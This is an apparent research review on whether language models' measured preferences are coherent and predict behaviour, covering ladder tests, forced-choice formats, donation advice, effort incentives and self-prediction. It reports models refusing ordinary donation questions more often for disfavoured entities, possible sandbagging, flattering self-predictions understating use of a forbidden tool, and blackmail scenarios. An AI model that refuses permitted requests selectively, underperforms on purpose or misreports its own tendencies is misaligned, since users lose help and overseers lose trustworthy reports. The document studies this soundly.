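A model's rankings may differ between contexts because its preferences change, or because it chooses what suits the piece it is writing on someone's behalf. An answer that fits a Reddit post may reflect what the model expects the user to want, while the Assistant's own preferences stay the same. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments did not separate these two explanations. Even if the Assistant's preferences are stable, knowing them is little help in predicting what the model will choose while writing the post. There is also no clear reason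 to assume that the bare question shows the model's true preferences. It produced formal, essay-like reasoning, and only the Reddit post's rankings differed more from those in other contexts.

### Changing what the options say

A third test keeps the question and the task the same but changes the options slightly. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) applied this test to statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list. Each statement was placed in the middle of a "ladder" of seven versions, ordered from worst to best. A ladder about a recession, for instance, could run from very deep to very mild. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, people revised some of them, and GPT-5.5 checked that the order was clear, leaving 100 ladders.

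The researchers compared every version with the same 30 outside statements, 20 times each. Let p₁ to p₇ be the rates at which a model chooses the seven versions over one of those statements. The model passes if

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

so a single fall anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of these sequences passed. The models nearly always recognised the better version when they saw two from the same ladder, with an average accuracy of 97.3%. A model could therefore prefer the fifth version to the fourth, yet choose the fourth more often when the alternative was some third statement.

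| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and the middle-sized model did best of those with reasoning. This conflicts with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that coherence rises with capability. But reasoning helped much less outside that family, and it made GLM-4.5 worse. Ajayi and colleagues also point out that developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

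The strongest reply is that the test is too strict. A model with an independent 91.7% chance of getting each of a sequence's six steps right would pass only 59.5% of the time (0.917⁶). The researchers' less strict measures gave better results. The closest curve without reversals explained about 93% of the variation in the win rates. The researchers also tested how well a version's place on its ladder, together with the identity of the outside statement, predicted held-out choices. When they compared a trial in which the model chose the ladder statement with one in which it did not, the prediction gave the first a higher probability of that choice 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% after they shuffled the places on the ladder.

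The test can also be too lenient, because a model passes if its choices never respond to the version. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its win rates were unusually flat, and with reasoning it had the lowest share of sequences with a statistically significant trend (58%). That share also fell in all three GPT-5.4 models when they reasoned. Some of the apparent benefit of reasoning may therefore come from choices that ignore the difference between versions. This probably doesn't explain the whole benefit, because reasoning also made the held-out choices of all three models more predictable.

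The results conflict less with Mazeika and colleagues' than the researchers suggest, because many of the held-out pairs in the earlier study were easy comparisons between very different outcomes. A user who relies on a model to weigh similar options needs the finer coherence that the ladders test, which these models often lack.

### Letting the model decline to choose

A forced choice requires an answer even when the model has no preference, or when its preference would depend on details that the question leaves out. Khan and colleagues tested Mazeika and colleagues' findings by asking GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a neutral option, its answers implied a ranking of nationalities, but on a five-point scale with one, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

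Forced choices also complicate comparisons between what a model says in general and what it chooses in a specific case. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions about principles such as fairness and attitudes to risk, and paired each with several concrete scenarios. They defined the deviation as

D = |P(A | scenario) − P(A)|

where P(A) is how often the model favours principle A in the general question. If a model endorses a principle 90% of the time but follows it in only 53% of the scenarios, the deviation is 0.37. The average was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers had to exclude Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions, even though they had asked it to choose.

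Some of these deviations are not inconsistencies. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians. It would not swerve into two people to save five, which the researchers count as a deviation. But someone could consistently accept sacrificing one person to save five and reject sacrificing two. Lydia Nottingham, who worked on a later study of the same gap, objects to prompts that cast the model as a person choosing a romantic partner, and to treating a forced choice of pronoun for a nurse or an engineer as evidence of gender bias.

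The later study, *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026), tested 24 models on 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To measure stated preferences, the researchers asked the models which of two values should take priority. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which each action supported different values, and ranked the values by how often the models' choices favoured them. They call this ranking "revealed", although the dilemmas were hypothetical.

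In some versions, the models could also answer "equal" or "depends". "Equal" expresses indifference (x ∼ y), while "depends" may mean that the model has no general ranking of the two values. The researchers left both answers out of the rankings.

| General questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Forced | Higher in general; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
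| "Equal" and "depends" allowed | "Equal" and "depends" allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The first change, letting the model answer "equal", probably raises the correlation by removing weak preferences. A model might clearly rank truthfulness above creativity but have no general preference between privacy and respect. If it has to pick one anyway, its answer may reflect position bias or a detail of the wording, which adds noise to the ranking. If it can answer "equal", the ranking depends more on its firm preferences.

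Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas removes much of the evidence. A model that answered "depends" to 95% of them would leave only 150 decisions for ranking 16 values, and some Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly all of them. A correlation near zero is then weak evidence that a model's stated values fail to guide its decisions. The figure of 0.7 describes the preferences a model does express, so it may overstate how well the model's general answers predict its choices when it tends to avoid ranking the values.

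The answer format also affected whether more capable models appeared to have a closer match between the two rankings. Among the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark results, the correlation between capability and closeness of match was 0.58 when models could give neutral answers to the general questions. When they had to choose, the correlation was −0.2, which is not statistically significant.

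Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This should have closed the gap if the only cause was that the models had lost track of their stated priorities. It helped a few models, but many did worse, including all the Claude models tested. Another possible explanation for the neutral answers, suggested by a reader of Nottingham's review, is that language models' strong preferences may concern things like repetitive work or meaningless text rather than choices between abstract values such as privacy and justice.

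The better format depends on what the measurement is for. An agent often has to act, so a forced dilemma can show what it would choose. But if it could ask the user or decline the task, a forced answer may predict a choice it would never make in practice.

### What a credible study should report

The following checks would let readers judge how much of a result comes from the method:

- The exact prompts and settings, including whether the model reasoned before answering.
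- The correlation between results from at least two different kinds of instrument. A forced choice and a prediction of that same choice are too similar to count.
- The results for both orders of the options, and how often swapping them reversed the choice.
- The results in the deployment contexts to which the conclusions apply, with the effects of paraphrasing and repetition for comparison.
- Whether the model's choices respond correctly when the researchers make an option slightly better or worse.
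- The results with and without a neutral answer, along with the rates of neutral answers, refusals and unscorable replies for every model, including those left out of the main analysis.
- Separate evidence for the order of the preferences and for the distances or exchange rates between them.
- The result of running the same analysis on simulated data with no real effect.
- An analysis plan that the researchers registered before collecting the data, as Khan and colleagues recommend, and the results of any deliberate attempts to overturn the finding by changing the method.

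## Do measured preferences carry over into other behaviour?

A preference could stay the same across all question formats and still affect only a model's answers to questions about preferences. To test whether it also affects other behaviour, researchers measure it in one set of conversations and look for it in others, where users ask for advice or a piece of work without asking what the model prefers. The conversations need to be separate because a model that has just named a favourite may stick to it only to be consistent.

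### Advice, refusals and reading questions

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Their February preprint, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, covers five leading models from two developers. The researchers identify the models only as Models A to E. They also withhold the names of the 72 "entities" that the models had to compare, though the prompts show that a person could donate money to these entities.

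Each model chose between the two entities in every possible pair (2,556 pairs) five times, and the researchers converted the choices into Elo scores. In separate conversations, each model ranked 36 of the entities in a single reply. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 for every model. The researchers also asked the models to rank entities alphabetically. These alphabetical rankings were almost exactly right and were unrelated to the preference rankings.

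Next, a simulated user said they had won $1,000 in a lottery and asked which of two entities to donate it to. Elo scores based on the advice correlated with the preference scores at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the preference question was already close to a request for advice. The models had to say which entity had "the most positive impact on the world", which many donors also want to know. The paired donation advice matched the paired preference choices more closely than the models' direct rankings did. The models gave much the same verdict on an entity whether or not someone's money was at stake. This consistency matters to anyone who asks for advice, but the verdict could be a belief about which entities do the most good rather than a preference.

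The donation prompt also included the sentence "I understand that this is a subjective decision", because models had often refused, saying the choice was subjective. The researchers acknowledge that the sentence may have given the models permission to use their own preferences. They also made the models begin their replies with a statement of compliance. The correlations therefore apply to recommendations the models made under some pressure to give one.

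To study the refusals, the researchers dropped the compliance statement and counted how many attempts each donation question needed, up to a limit of 100. All five models refused more often when a question involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Model D refused about 1.3 million times over 15,336 questions, or roughly 85 times per question.

The models also explained their refusals differently depending on the entity. When Models C, D and E refused questions about the quarter of entities they ranked highest, they called the choice a personal decision 96–99% of the time. For the lowest quarter, they did so 51–61% of the time and appealed to neutrality more often. A model may have good reason not to recommend a poor cause, but a user who sees one refusal can't tell that the model would have answered more readily about a different entity.

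The researchers then used BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions about short passages, to test whether preferences affect the quality of a model's work. The user said that a correct answer would win $1,000 for a named entity, and each model answered 9,427 questions for each of the 72 entities. The table gives each behaviour's correlation with the model's preferences. A positive figure for refusals means the model refused more often for entities it ranked lower.

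| Model | Donation advice (pairs) | Refusals of donation questions | BoolQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.24 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.10 |

Only Models B and C were significantly more accurate for entities they preferred. Even Model C's accuracy rose only from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred. The correlation can be high despite such a small effect because it measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, rather than by how much. Averaging over thousands of questions makes tiny differences between entities detectable.

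A second set of 3,270 questions gave the same pattern, and Model D's negative correlation on that set (−0.29) was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that a positive result in two models would count as weak evidence of generalisation. The reversal in Model D suggests that something other than preference may also affect the results. For example, a controversial name in the prompt might distract a model from the passage.

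### What the agentic tests can exclude

Slama and colleagues also gave the models tasks that required a computer terminal and web searches. They used 53 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 16 hacking challenges from Cybench. In the prompt, they promised a donation to one of the model's five most preferred or five least preferred entities. No model did significantly better when the donation was for an entity it preferred.

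This null result comes from 2,650 attempts per model on GAIA and 800 on Cybench, half of them for preferred entities. If a model succeeds about half the time and its attempts are independent, the standard error of the difference between the two halves is

√(0.25/n + 0.25/n)

where n is the number of attempts in each half. That is 1.9 percentage points on GAIA and 3.5 on Cybench. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the researchers would need a true gap of about 5 points on GAIA or 10 on Cybench. The real test was probably somewhat more sensitive, because the models attempted the same tasks for both groups of entities. But a gap of 0.6 points, like Model C's on BoolQ, could require more than 100,000 attempts in each half.

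The experiment is therefore evidence against severe underperformance for disliked entities, but not against a slight loss of quality. The researchers call it underpowered. The incentive was also weak. The size of the donation depended on the share of all tasks solved, so each task had little effect on it.

In all these experiments, the researchers minimised the models' reasoning to measure automatic responses, so a model that would hold back only after thinking about who benefits had little opportunity to do so. Slama and colleagues say they did not measure sandbagging directly, although they treat preference-driven behaviour as one possible precondition for it.

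### Preferred outcomes as incentives

A null result is easier to interpret if the same test can detect changes in effort from other causes. Zhou and Ackerman included comparisons to check this in their June 2026 preprint, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, but left out the most advanced ones because of cost.

They first fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices, as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The outcomes fell into four groups: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and enacting political policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and group.

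Each model then wrote pairs of essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, or translations from Chinese. The two prompts in a pair contained the same task, but each included a promise that a sponsor would fund a different outcome if the piece won a competition. One outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two pieces in both orders without seeing the promises, and the majority verdict decided the winner. There were 8,400 pairs.

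The researchers ran three more comparisons with the same kinds of task. In one, they urged the model to try hard. In another, they told the model it was "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled". In the last, they compared the results when success would fund something harmful with those from a competition in which nothing was at stake.

| First version of the prompt | Second version | First version's win rate, ties excluded | 95% confidence interval |
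|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Exhortation to effort | No exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" | "Skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The judges declared a tie in 54% of the high–low pairs. The preferred outcome therefore produced the better piece in about 24 of every 100 pairs and the worse piece in about 22.

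The exhortation raised the win rate 26.8 points above chance, which shows that the models had room to improve and that the judges could detect better work. The upper end of the interval for preferred outcomes is only 3.6 points above chance, so any average benefit from offering a preferred outcome is probably less than one-seventh of the exhortation's effect.

Zhou and Ackerman also report that none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant benefit, while 25 did with the exhortation. This count is weaker evidence against a small effect, because each combination had about 138 untied pairs on average and, after the correction for 28 tests, would have needed a win rate of about 63% to count as significant.

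Other checks gave similar results. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The win rate did not rise significantly with the gap in utility, although it was highest (57.3%) in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps. The models solved 57.7% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench with a preferred outcome at stake, 59.5% with a dispreferred one and 57.3% with none.

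Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured in this way don't act as incentives. Their result for harmful outcomes complicates that conclusion, because models presumably disprefer those outcomes and produced worse work when success would cause them. The researchers chose these outcomes because post-training had probably taught models to avoid them, and did not place them on each model's utility scale. The worse work may be a mild form of refusal. The researchers removed outright refusals, but the remaining essays were still about 15 words shorter.

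Most of the low-ranked outcomes in the main test were still good, such as saving one person instead of 1,000, so the test mainly compared larger rewards with smaller ones. The policy group included outcomes that most of the models strongly disliked, such as a nationwide ban on abortion, but utility had no significant effect on quality in that group either.

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. The researchers asked five older models to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do various tasks. Ratings given before a task correlated at 0.33 with the judged quality of the work. In separate conversations, the models also tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher.

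But the tasks varied, and a model will rate "Count from 1 to 1 billion" low and also do it badly. The ratings also rose with a model's sense of mastery, so they may predict quality partly because models give higher ratings to tasks they can do well. Nahum and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by adding different opening lines to the same task. The promise of a $1,000 reward made models more likely to choose a task, but the motivating lines did not reliably improve their work. Telling a model that "there is no point in trying hard" reduced its effort, though that is close to an instruction. As in Zhou and Ackerman's study, incentives had much less effect on quality than direct statements about how hard to try.

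### General values and particular dilemmas

Models' general values also poorly predict their choices in particular dilemmas. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard psychological questionnaire about ten values, including security, achievement and power. The models then answered 15,000 multiple-choice questions derived from 3,000 Reddit posts, in which each option expressed a different value. The correlation between the questionnaire scores and the choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people, so the weak match is not unique to AI. With only ten values, a single correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant.

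When Huang and colleagues asked four of the models to pick the action that best reflected a given value, the models were right 88.7% of the time. The questions may explain some of the mismatch. In one post, a separated mother complains that her son's father plans to introduce the boy to a new partner without consulting her. The options include using her position as a parent to insist on being consulted and proposing a meeting. A model might choose the meeting because it is better advice, regardless of how it rates power as a value. This could also help explain why the choice profiles of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.99, and why the models' average profile matched the human average just as closely.

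*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) reports substantial gaps between six models' stated values and the actions they chose. The size of the gap varied with the value, culture and topic. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared how GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet said they ranked 16 values with rankings derived from their choices in dilemmas. The correlation was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly, but it came first in their choices. With 16 values, neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero, so the stated rankings were uninformative about the rankings derived from choices, but not clearly the reverse of them.

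Chiu and colleagues wanted to know whether values inferred from dilemmas could warn of risky behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and labelled each action with the values it expressed and the risks it involved. The researchers then calculated a relative risk:

RR = P(risky behaviour | action expresses the value) / P(risky behaviour | action does not)

Actions that expressed truthfulness were 78% less likely to involve power-seeking (relative risk 0.22), while actions that expressed care were 69% more likely to involve deception (relative risk 1.69). These figures don't show that a value carries over into other behaviour, because they come from the same dilemmas as the value rankings and partly reflect how one model applied two sets of labels to the same actions.

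A separate comparison with HarmBench is a better test, because that benchmark measures whether models assist with misuse such as cybercrime, which the dilemmas did not cover. Across 28 models, those that gave privacy a higher score in the dilemmas tended to be safer on HarmBench (a correlation of 0.51), while those that gave care a higher score tended to be less safe (−0.48). Six of the 16 values correlated significantly with HarmBench safety at the 5% level. By a rough calculation, only the correlation for sustainability (−0.55) would remain significant after correcting for testing 16 values.

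These correlations also describe differences between models, so they don't show that a particular model behaves more safely when it puts privacy first. A developer that puts more work into safety training might produce a model that both protects privacy and refuses harmful requests, without either tendency causing the other.

Preferences seem to carry over better between similar situations. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* used 15 established instruments to measure how much language models cared about their own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The results did not consistently predict the same models' choices in three games about shared resources and collective risks. But a statistical model fitted to choices in one game had some predictive value in the others. All three games involve a partner and trade-offs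 between several aims, whereas the instruments mostly isolate one preference at a time. The statistical model also includes decision-making habits, so these may carry over too.

### Why advice and effort differ

The donation question requires the model to make the same comparison between outcomes as the preference question. An essay or reading question doesn't require comparing outcomes, and who benefits doesn't affect what a good answer contains. If a model's ranking of outcomes mattered only when it had to choose between them, the ranking would predict its donation advice well but would be a poor predictor of its effort on essays and reading questions.

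One explanation is that the utility scores record which outcome a model judges better, but that this judgement doesn't motivate the model to work harder. Zhou and Ackerman favour this view, which is compatible with Slama and colleagues' suggestion that the preferences are associations learned in training. They would still count as preferences in the behavioural sense.

Alternatively, training may prevent the preferences from affecting effort. Developers reward good answers regardless of who benefits, which may teach a model to work equally hard for everyone. The exhortation results show that models don't make their maximum effort by default, but their default effort could still be the same for every beneficiary. The poorer work for harmful causes would then be an exception that models learned from safety training.

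The tests may also be too weak to detect an effect. This is a serious possibility for the agentic tasks, but Zhou and Ackerman's larger experiment leaves room only for a small average effect under its conditions. The models might have doubted that a sponsor would fund anything or recognised the competition as a test, and the prompts told them to focus solely on the task. However, harmful outcomes changed the quality of the work in the same kind of competition, so the models were not simply ignoring the stated consequences.

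Researchers could separate these explanations in several ways:

- Test the same network at different stages of post-training. If training for helpfulness suppresses the effect, effort should depend more on preferences at the earlier stages.
- Place harmful and ordinary outcomes on one utility scale. A steady fall in quality as utility falls would suggest that the preferences have motivational force. A sudden drop at recognisably harmful outcomes would point to safety training.
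- Steer the internal direction that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma while the model reads about a reward. If this changes which reward the model chooses but not how well it works for it, choice and effort probably depend on different mechanisms.
- Train a model to work slightly less hard for certain beneficiaries, then check how large the difference must be before the test detects it.
- Reward good work with a task that the model reliably chooses. The incentives in both studies concerned outside beneficiaries or policies, so the results may not extend to preferences about the work itself, such as the aversion to long, tedious tasks that Wang and colleagues found.

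## Can a model's choices be predicted in situations nobody has tested?

Developers can test a model in only a small fraction of the situations it will meet, so they have to predict its behaviour in the rest. The difficulty depends on what is new about the situation:

- New pairs of known options. Researchers have compared both options with others, but never with each other.
- New options of a known kind. They have measured the model's choices among many writing tasks, and want to know how it would rank a writing task that nobody has offered it.
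- New kinds of situation. They have measured choices between imagined outcomes, and want to know what the model would do in charge of a company's email.

Mazeika and colleagues predicted held-out choices with 92% accuracy, but these choices were new pairings of outcomes they had already scored using dozens of other comparisons. The result therefore shows only that one ranking fits the model's answers to one type of question. To predict choices about a new option, researchers also need a rule that turns a description of the option into a score, as Gilg and colleagues' probe did for topics missing from its training data. In a new kind of situation, the score may not affect behaviour at all. Zhou and Ackerman's utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices between outcomes, but were almost no help in predicting how well a model would write an essay to bring those outcomes about.

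There is also less evidence about how well a method predicts choices in new kinds of situation. A researcher can measure accuracy precisely on thousands of held-out pairs, but testing a method in three kinds of situation gives only three results, however many questions each kind includes. Those results are a guide to a fourth kind only if it resembles the first three.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a model answers exam questions correctly, and a user then insists that the answers are wrong. Researchers measure how often the model changes its answer and compare the results with two forecasts. The figures are invented.

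| Subject | Measured rate | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 0% | 45% |
| Biology | 30% | 10% | 35% |
| Physics | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Law | 60% | 25% | 35% |

Let yᵢ be the measured rate in subject i, ŷᵢ the forecast, and C the number of subjects. Two of the usual scores are

mean absolute error = (1/C) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

signed bias = (1/C) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)

The other is the correlation between the forecasts and the measured rates. Forecast A has a correlation of 0.76, a mean error of 30 percentage points and a bias of −30 points, so it is far too low but gives a fair idea of which subjects the model gives in on most often. Forecast B has a correlation of −0.32, a mean error of 15 points and no bias, so it would be the better guide to how often the model gives in overall, but a poor guide to how that rate varies by subject.

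Measurement noise limits the correlation that any forecast can reach. If researchers run 20 trials in a subject where the true rate is 40%, the measured rate will typically be off by √(0.4 × 0.6/20), or 11 points. The noise ceiling is the correlation that someone who knew the true rates would achieve:

ceiling = √( V(true rates) / (V(true rates) + V(noise)) )

where V is the variance across subjects. If the true rates also have a standard deviation of 11 points, the ceiling is √0.5, or about 0.71. A correlation of 0.35 would then be half of what is possible. Without the ceiling, a low correlation could mean either that the forecast is bad or that there was nothing stable to predict.

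### Asking the model

The easiest way to find out what a model would do is to ask it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), a September preprint, tests how well this works across nine evaluations, including demographic bias, blackmail, giving in to pushback and lying under pressure. It covers six small or mid-sized models and three more advanced ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). It tests the three advanced models with reasoning both on and off, which makes 12 model entries in total.

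The researchers split each evaluation into conditions, such as exam subjects, and measured how often each model showed the behaviour in each condition. They then asked the model to predict these rates, for example by asking in how many out of 100 such situations it would change its answer. They chose the prompts using one set of conditions and scored the predictions on another, after writing down what they expected to find. They left out combinations of model and evaluation with a noise ceiling below about 0.71, and counted the correlation as zero when a model gave the same prediction for every condition.

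| Who answers | About whom | Information provided | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model | AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| The model | Itself | Its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The model | The same measured rates | 0.28 |
| The model | Itself | The exact test items | 0.24 |
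| The model | AI agents in general | The exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models, averaged | Themselves | The exact test items | 0.35 |

Models' direct reports about themselves were almost useless for predicting their choices. Models predicted better when they saw the exact test items, but their predictions still reached only 27% of the noise ceiling in the median case. Seeing the items would help any predictor, so this improvement isn't evidence of self-knowledge. To test for self-knowledge, the researchers kept the information the same and asked about either the model itself or "capable AI agents in general". Models that knew their own tendencies should do better when asked about themselves, but the models tested did not.

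The other models' averaged answers about themselves predicted the target model even better, at 0.35, but averaging gave them a slight advantage because it cancels some individual errors. In a fairer test using one model's answers at a time, the average correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with another model's.

The comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 has a similar problem, since Claude may simply be better at reading a table of past results. The researchers therefore had the six smaller models read one another's records as well as their own. Predictions correlated with behaviour at 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's. The useful information was in the record, and models were no better at interpreting their own.

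The question about AI agents still described the situation in the second person ("you"), so a model might have answered it by imagining itself. To check, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions in the third person. With the exact items, the correlations were 0.37 for questions about the model and 0.38 for questions about agents in general. Models did answer the two questions differently, and the resulting rankings of the conditions correlated at only 0.52. But the difference between a model's two answers did not predict how its behaviour differed from other models' behaviour.

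Models might also deliberately misreport their tendencies. The researchers tried a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects, in which the model reports how many behaviours on a list it would show, but not which ones. The correlation between these reports and actual behaviour was 0.00. The researchers also tried asking in slang and remarking that models do this all the time, which produced informative answers from one model on one evaluation but failed on the others. They accept that they can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

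### The flattering bias

Models consistently predicted better behaviour and performance for themselves than for AI agents in general. Across the six evaluations of harmful behaviour, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for agents in general, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. They also predicted higher exam accuracy for themselves. In another comparison, this time with measured behaviour, models were asked about an evaluation in which a model under growing pressure can use a tool that its instructions forbid. When given only a description of the evaluation, every model predicted that it would never use the tool, which understated the measured rates by an average of 42 points.

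Blandfort and Pawar recommend avoiding most of this bias by asking about AI agents in general. That may make forecasts more accurate on average, but not individually. With the exact items, the signed bias was −9 points for questions about the model and −2 points for questions about agents, but the mean absolute errors were 23 and 24 points. Some answers about agents were also too pessimistic. When the evaluation offered extra marks for choosing an answer the model believed to be wrong, the models' descriptions of themselves were only 2 points too low on average, while their answers about agents were 31 points too high. The researchers added this analysis after seeing the test results. The safest conclusion is that a model's statement that it would not do something provides little reassurance.

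More capable models may still prove better at predicting their own choices. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the correlation for self-reports was 0.02 higher for the three advanced models than for the smaller ones (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), which is compatible with a modest improvement. In the evaluations with long tasks, the models saw only the opening state, so their poor predictions could reflect how hard it is to foresee the course of a long interaction.

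The researchers also had another model write substitute scenarios from a description of each condition, then measured how the tested models behaved in them. The average correlation with the real results was only 0.14, but for the scenarios about blackmail, leaks and letting someone die it was 0.56, the best result of any method. That fell to 0.27 when the researchers also showed the scenario-writing model the real items. The model copied the format of an email inbox but often left out the pressures that had led models to misbehave, a problem that could also affect developers' simulated deployments.

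### Training a model to predict itself

Felix Binder and colleagues had a more hopeful result earlier, in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained models to predict properties of their own responses, and interpreted the results as evidence that the models had privileged access to themselves. Blandfort and Pawar reply that predicting one response is different from predicting a tendency. Reading a prompt starts the computation that produces the reply, so training might teach a model to report something about that reply, such as its second word. But no single computation contains the rate at which a model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar haven't tested this interpretation directly.

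Their own training experiment supports part of this. They trained four models on records of how readily each had agreed with various kinds of statement. For kinds of statement missing from the training data, the correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's predictions and its behaviour rose from 0.46 to 0.93 after training. A model can therefore learn to report at least a narrow tendency in its own behaviour.

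Training on these records also changed the tendency. Llama's bias towards agreeing shifted by an average of 27 percentage points, and Gemma's by 5. A developer would have to measure the behaviour again after training, and might need to repeat the process until the predictions and the behaviour matched. The benefit also did not generalise widely. Predictions from exact items in the nine evaluations did not consistently improve. Self-reports about demographic bias improved for all four models trained this way, but for three of them part of the gain came from their behaviour becoming more typical, and so easier for anyone to predict.

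### Using other models' behaviour

The most accurate method in Blandfort and Pawar's study predicts that a model will behave in each condition as the other models did on average, with no input from the model itself. Its forecasts had an average correlation of 0.53 with measured behaviour, a mean error of 18 points and almost no bias.

| Evaluation | Other models' average behaviour | Model's own prediction from the exact items |
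|---|---|---|
| Picking a wrong answer for marks | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Exam accuracy | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Giving in to pushback | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Using a forbidden tool | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Handing a customer to a human | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Demographic bias | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Blackmail, leaks and letting someone die | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Breaking an airline's policy | −0.09 | 0.11 |

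Predicting a model's behaviour from the average of other models works when the situation largely determines the behaviour. For example, a hard exam subject is hard for every model. The method fails when a model is unusual, because averaging removes the differences between models. Suppose four models break a rule more often when a user is angry, and a fifth breaks it more often when a user is friendly. The average of the first four ranks the situations in the wrong order for the fifth. Adding more typical models would make the forecast more precise, but it would still be wrong.

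To estimate how much of a model's behaviour is its own, the researchers calculate

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the others' average, and c is the noise ceiling. With a correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.9, the share is 56%. Their estimates range from about 4% for exam accuracy to about 97% for breaking an airline's policy. The second figure is uncertain, because it comes from only seven conditions per model, and the others' average had reached a correlation of 0.32 on the conditions used for choosing prompts. The share also depends on which models are in the comparison.

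Asking the model helps little here. For the airline's policy, showing a model its own past results gave a correlation of only 0.15. Across all the evaluations, predictions from the exact items added a little information to the others' average. After the researchers removed what the average could explain, a correlation of 0.12 remained, and it came mostly from demographic bias and giving in to pushback.

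This method also requires someone to have tested the other models in the same conditions, so it can't predict behaviour in a situation nobody has tested. It is most useful for estimating how a new model will do on an expensive test that similar models have already taken. It would be a poor way to rule out misalignment, because a misaligned model may not behave like the others.

### Inferring a belief and predicting the decisions

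Another approach uses several of a model's answers to infer a hidden quantity, then uses that quantity to predict its other answers. The September preprint *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* applies this to beliefs. The researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deception game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, they asked 16 questions in separate prompts. Three were about the probability of the event, and the other 13 were about decisions, such as whether to test the patient.

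They assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, represents the model's degree of belief in each case. The probability that the model takes an action then depends on z:

logit P(action) = α + β logit(z)

where logit(p) is the log-odds of p, and β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. They estimated α and β for each question from one set of cases. For a new case, they inferred z from some of the answers and predicted the rest.

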